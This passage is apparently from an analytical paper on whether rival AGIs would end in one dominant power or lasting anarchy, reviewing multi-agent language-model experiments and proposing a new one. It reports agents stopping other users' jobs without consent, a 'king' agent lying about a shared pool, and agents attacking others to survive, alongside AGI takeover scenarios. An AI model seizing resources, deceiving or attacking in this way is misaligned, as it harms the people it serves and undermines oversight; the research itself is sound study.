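The number of successful AI companies is poor evidence that many AI contenders could coexist, because these companies compete for customers under laws that protect the loser's property. A developer that loses half its sales still owns its data centres, and a more capable rival that broke into them would face prosecution. Market shares therefore measure how price and quality affect sales, and they provide almost no information about how a lead in force would affect the division of computing power.

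A forecast based on the market structure that exists under law could be wrong in either direction. A market with ten equal firms might collapse into hegemony if the law disappeared and one firm could take over the others' computers, while a market with one dominant firm might become a lasting anarchy if several smaller firms had secure data centres of their own. Law also leads firms to spend little on attack and to rent their best models to competitors. Hoffman notes that renting out models spreads the benefits of progress and favours a multipolar outcome. An agent that expected conquest would be more likely to keep its best model to itself.

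Records of cyberattacks would be more useful. Researchers could use them to measure how often a more capable attacker gains control of a defended system, how long it keeps control, and how much of the stolen computing power the owner recovers. But these attacks take place in a world with police and courts, and most thieves want money or information rather than the victim's whole resource base. Simulations with language models can remove the law altogether, but their setting is artificial.

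### Many agents and human safety

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome because it spreads the risk. Suppose each AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values agree with humanity's. A single AGI gives people a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. With 20 AGIs, the chance that at least one is aligned rises to 88 per cent, and even weak humans might survive as its allies.

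The 88 per cent figure holds only if the AGIs are independent of one another. If developers all use the same flawed training method, all 20 may go wrong. An aligned AGI would also have to survive among rivals that care only about power, and even a stable anarchy could leave it with very little. Suppose it spends some of its resources on people's welfare, so the share it spends on fighting is a fifth lower than its only rival's. In the contest over land, it would end up with 44 per cent of the resources at m = 0.5, but only 12 per cent at m = 0.9.

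Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war between AGIs might also make humanity a civilian casualty, and that a single gamble on one AGI could then be safer. A singleton could end arms races, as Bostrom points out, but if it turned out badly, there would be no other society to flee to or learn from. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, expects competing superintelligences to ignore the interests of everyone outside their contest. In Hirshleifer's ratio form, likewise, a party with no force of its own receives nothing, however many armed contenders survive.

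## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Hirshleifer's conditions apply to contenders that produce, seize and defend resources, so an experiment would have to let AI agents do all three. An agent's winnings would have to strengthen it in later rounds, and the experimenter would have to set the decisiveness of fighting, m, both below and above 1. To test the income condition, the experimenter would also have to make agents drop out if they earned too little. Researchers have let language-model agents compete for, steal and rule over resources, but no experiment described here combines all these features.

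### Crowding a shared resource

In the simplest experiments, agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a resource, such as a charging slot. If requests exceed capacity, the system overloads. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 such experiments with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller models from the same companies in 53.8 per cent. Four agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31 per cent.

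Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike from the same history and therefore make their requests at the same time. But they acknowledge that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts assigned. With three agents and a capacity of one, agents told to be cautious overloaded the system 25 per cent of the time, while agents told to be optimistic did so 89 per cent of the time.

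The figure for larger models is also hard to reconcile with another in the same paper. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so the average agent must have contributed to overloads in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members contributed to overloads in only 21 per cent of rounds on average.

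In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents built on much smaller models and varied the capacity from one to six. When the ratio of capacity to population was below about 0.5, populations with varied models and a learning rule overloaded the system more often than agents that made requests at random, and above that ratio they overloaded it less often. However, the random agents had an advantage because Johnson set their rate of requests to match the capacity.

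Johnson also reports that some agents do very well while the system fails. With a capacity of one, the system overloaded in about 92 per cent of rounds, but the most successful type of agent won 84 per cent of the time. The scoring rule also counts holding back during an overload as a win, so most of these wins went to agents that did not use the resource.

Agents that reason alike can underuse a resource as well as crowd it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, but groups of one model, Sol, completed 6.0 on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a basis for making different choices.

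These games are closer to amorphy than to anarchy. An agent can crowd others out of this round's capacity, as one fish can eat food another would have eaten, but it cannot take anything they hold or keep anything for the next round. Agents cannot use force, so m does not apply. The finding that more capable agents can do worse together is evidence about coordination and does not show whether one of them would come to dominate.

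### Agents working for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied more realistic tasks. Each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages but had to share a limited resource. The paper compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

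| Setting | Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | A budget for model use, shared by 4 to 16 researchers | 30% | 64% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 71% | 84% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

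The research setting comes closest to seizure, because agents could stop or shrink one another's jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the interference freed budget for more valuable jobs. But an agent that stopped a rival's job gained no extra power to stop the next one, and every run started with a new budget.

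Much of the loss came from inaction. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Claude teams evidently needed coordination more than a ruler. Adding a leader helped teams of every size, even when the leader could only give advice, and in the clinic, better instructions alone raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent.

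The coordinator's success doesn't support hegemony either, because it was instructed to serve everyone. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) made one of four agents a "king", with the right to move last and take whatever remained of a shared pool that regrew after each round. GPT-5 agents preserved the pool for 12 rounds in every run when they had equal rights, but never when one of them was king. Across six models, adding a king reduced the share of runs in which the pool survived by an average of 77 per cent, and by 87 per cent when the king could also lie about the pool's size. Because the rules appointed the king, the experiment shows how models use power but not how one of them might acquire it.

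### Contests without conquest

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a contest that is mathematically the same as the ratio form with m = 1. Agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. In one example, two agents each valued the resource at 2, so at the Nash equilibrium each would bid 0.5, a quarter of that value. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. In a ten-round game they cut their bids to as little as 0.1, which left both better off.

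The prompt had told the agents how to cooperate. It explained that lowering all bids together would leave the shares unchanged, and it advised them to punish any agent that took advantage. Yao and colleagues also found that cooperation faded as the last round approached. Agents could not use their winnings for later bids, so no lead could grow, and m was always 1.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game in which agents can attack each other and the first attack ends the game. War broke out in 65 per cent of games with two agents and 81 per cent of games with three. If every agent had the same independent chance of attacking, adding a third would raise the rate to about 79 per cent. This comparison is rough, because some models attacked much more readily than others. Public messages reduced the rate for two agents to 42.5 per cent, and telling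 them which round would be the last raised it to 100 per cent. The results cover only the outbreak of war, because the game ends before any agent can use what it won.

### Robbery, submission and rule

*Artificial Leviathan*, an early simulation by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), has more of the features of anarchy. Nine GPT-3.5 agents each start with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. They can farm, trade or rob one another of food or land. A victim can resist, or submit to the robber in return for protection. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler, in one case by day 21.

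Across 85 runs, robberies made up 39 per cent of actions before there was a single ruler and 4 per cent afterwards, while farming and trade increased. Dai and colleagues compare this to Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by accepting a sovereign.

The rules did much to produce this result. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates with it. Each submission therefore reduced the number of independent agents by one, and nothing could increase it again. Under these rules, even a small chance of submission leads to a single ruler if the simulation runs long enough. The rules also caused part of the fall in violence, because subordinates could not resist their superiors.

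Conquest in Hirshleifer's sense played little part. The chance of winning a fight depended on the difference between two agents' fixed strengths, so capturing land did not help an agent win the next fight. Dai and colleagues also kept these differences small to prevent one agent from dominating too early. An agent one standard deviation above average would beat an agent one standard deviation below only 60 per cent of the time. Memory mattered more. Agents that could remember only the most recent events took much longer to accept a ruler, or never did, because they forgot their defeats.

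*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents form ranks of authority. It cites *Artificial Leviathan* as a predecessor and notes that researchers have rarely studied how authority develops over long periods.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents can kill others and take their energy. When two agents had little energy and no other source of it, GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50 per cent and the two Claude models in none. An attack eliminates its target, so the decisiveness of conflict cannot vary in this simulation.

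*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) describes a war game in which captured resources support further conquest. Seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents play states in ancient China under rules similar to those of the board game Diplomacy. Each captured supply centre can support another army. The larger combined force always wins a battle, which corresponds to an infinitely high value of Hirshleifer's decisiveness parameter m. However, a state can add only one army per round, which slows the growth of a lead.

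In 11 games with the standard prompts, the state of Yan won seven. A win need not mean hegemony, because a state wins either by holding 14 of the 27 centres or by having the most after 20 rounds. In two other versions, which changed only the weakest state's prompt, at least half the games ended in stalemate. Chan attributes such differences to the agents' accumulated memories. But the games in each version formed a single series, with memories carried from game to game, so they are closer to one long observation than to independent ones. The prompts also gave the states different traits, such as a talent for attack or defence.

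Dominance was common in these simulations, but none of them shows that high decisiveness caused it. It came from permanent submission in *Artificial Leviathan* and from an appointed king in Borah's experiment, while Chan's game never varied the rule for winning battles.

### What role-play can show

A language model that plays a starving agent loses nothing when the agent dies. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that models trained to predict text can describe conflicts of interest without having any interests of their own. In one part of their experiment with 540 agents, each agent needed an average of 13.75 units per period to stay solvent. The system granted every request in full, and no agent could harm another, but between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents still went bankrupt, depending on the model. The Claude agents that failed had asked for an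 average of 13.4 units, slightly less than they needed.

Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were following the familiar story of a shared resource that everyone must conserve, although the rules gave them no reason to hold back. The threat of bankruptcy changed the plans of agents based on two of the three models. This does not show that those agents cared about surviving, because they could have been responding only to a number in their prompts.

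The wording of a prompt can influence agents as much as the stakes do. When Masumori and Ikegami told GPT-4o that the situation was a game, its attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. All their reported rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. The drop would then be from five attacks to one, which is some evidence of an effect but could be due to chance.

Companies deploy agents by giving a model a prompt and some tools, as these experimenters do, so a role-play experiment like *Worse Together* is still fairly direct evidence about today's agents in similar jobs. It is much weaker evidence about agents that need computing power to keep running and have been trained or selected for obtaining it. A model that plays nine farmers for a few simulated weeks has not gone through anything like the natural selection that removed bad fighters among elephant seals.

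### The missing experiment

The simulation by de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues already provides part of a suitable design, although it uses simple programmed players instead of language models. Each player stakes a fixed fraction of its accumulated wealth, and the winner takes the loser's stake, so earlier gains fund later fights. If one player stakes 20 and the other 10, the richer player loses 2.4 on average at m = 0.5, breaks even at m = 1 and gains 4 at m = 2. The threshold, m = 1, is the same as Hirshleifer's. However, the simulation tracks how many players cooperate, defect or fight, and a test of hegemony would have to track how wealth is divided among them.

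A direct test could give four language-model agents 100 units of land or computing power, 40 to one agent and 20 to each of the others. In every round, each agent would divide its holding between production and fighting, and a program would redistribute all 100 units by the ratio form. Agents would carry their new holdings into the next round and drop out if their income stayed below the viability minimum, y, for several rounds. The table gives the predictions of the formulas derived earlier. The leader's share assumes that all four agents devote the same fraction to fighting and that none drops out.

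| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's share after ten rounds | Steady income of each of four | Survivors if y = 2 | Survivors if y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 14.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 6.3 | 4 | at most 2 |
| 1.2 | 96% | none | 1 | 1 |

The middle row separates Hirshleifer's two conditions. At m = 0.8 a lead shrinks, so if agents disappear only when the minimum viable income y is high, low income is the cause. Starting the agents with unequal resources also saves time, because a small lead at m = 1.2 grows so slowly at first that a short experiment could look stable.

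Programmed agents with equal fighting shares would produce the first column by arithmetic alone, so they should serve as a control. The open question is what language models would choose. They might all refuse to arm at m = 1.2, or ally against the leader before it dominates. At m = 0.5, they might fight so hard that they starved. The experimenter should therefore record each agent's fighting share and income as well as its holdings, and let agents exchange messages in some runs. If agents can submit to a ruler, they should also be able to withdraw, so that the rules do not make hierarchy permanent.

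Each combination of m and y would need many independent runs, with no memories carried over between them. The runs would also need to cover several different models and both neutral and warlike descriptions of the same rules. Downes and colleagues recommend another control, in which agents see the same accounts and warnings but are never eliminated. If the results were the same with and without elimination, the experiment would have measured how models respond to a description of scarcity. Researchers could get closer to agents that depend on their resources by training models over many games in which only the resources they kept counted as success, and then repeating the test.
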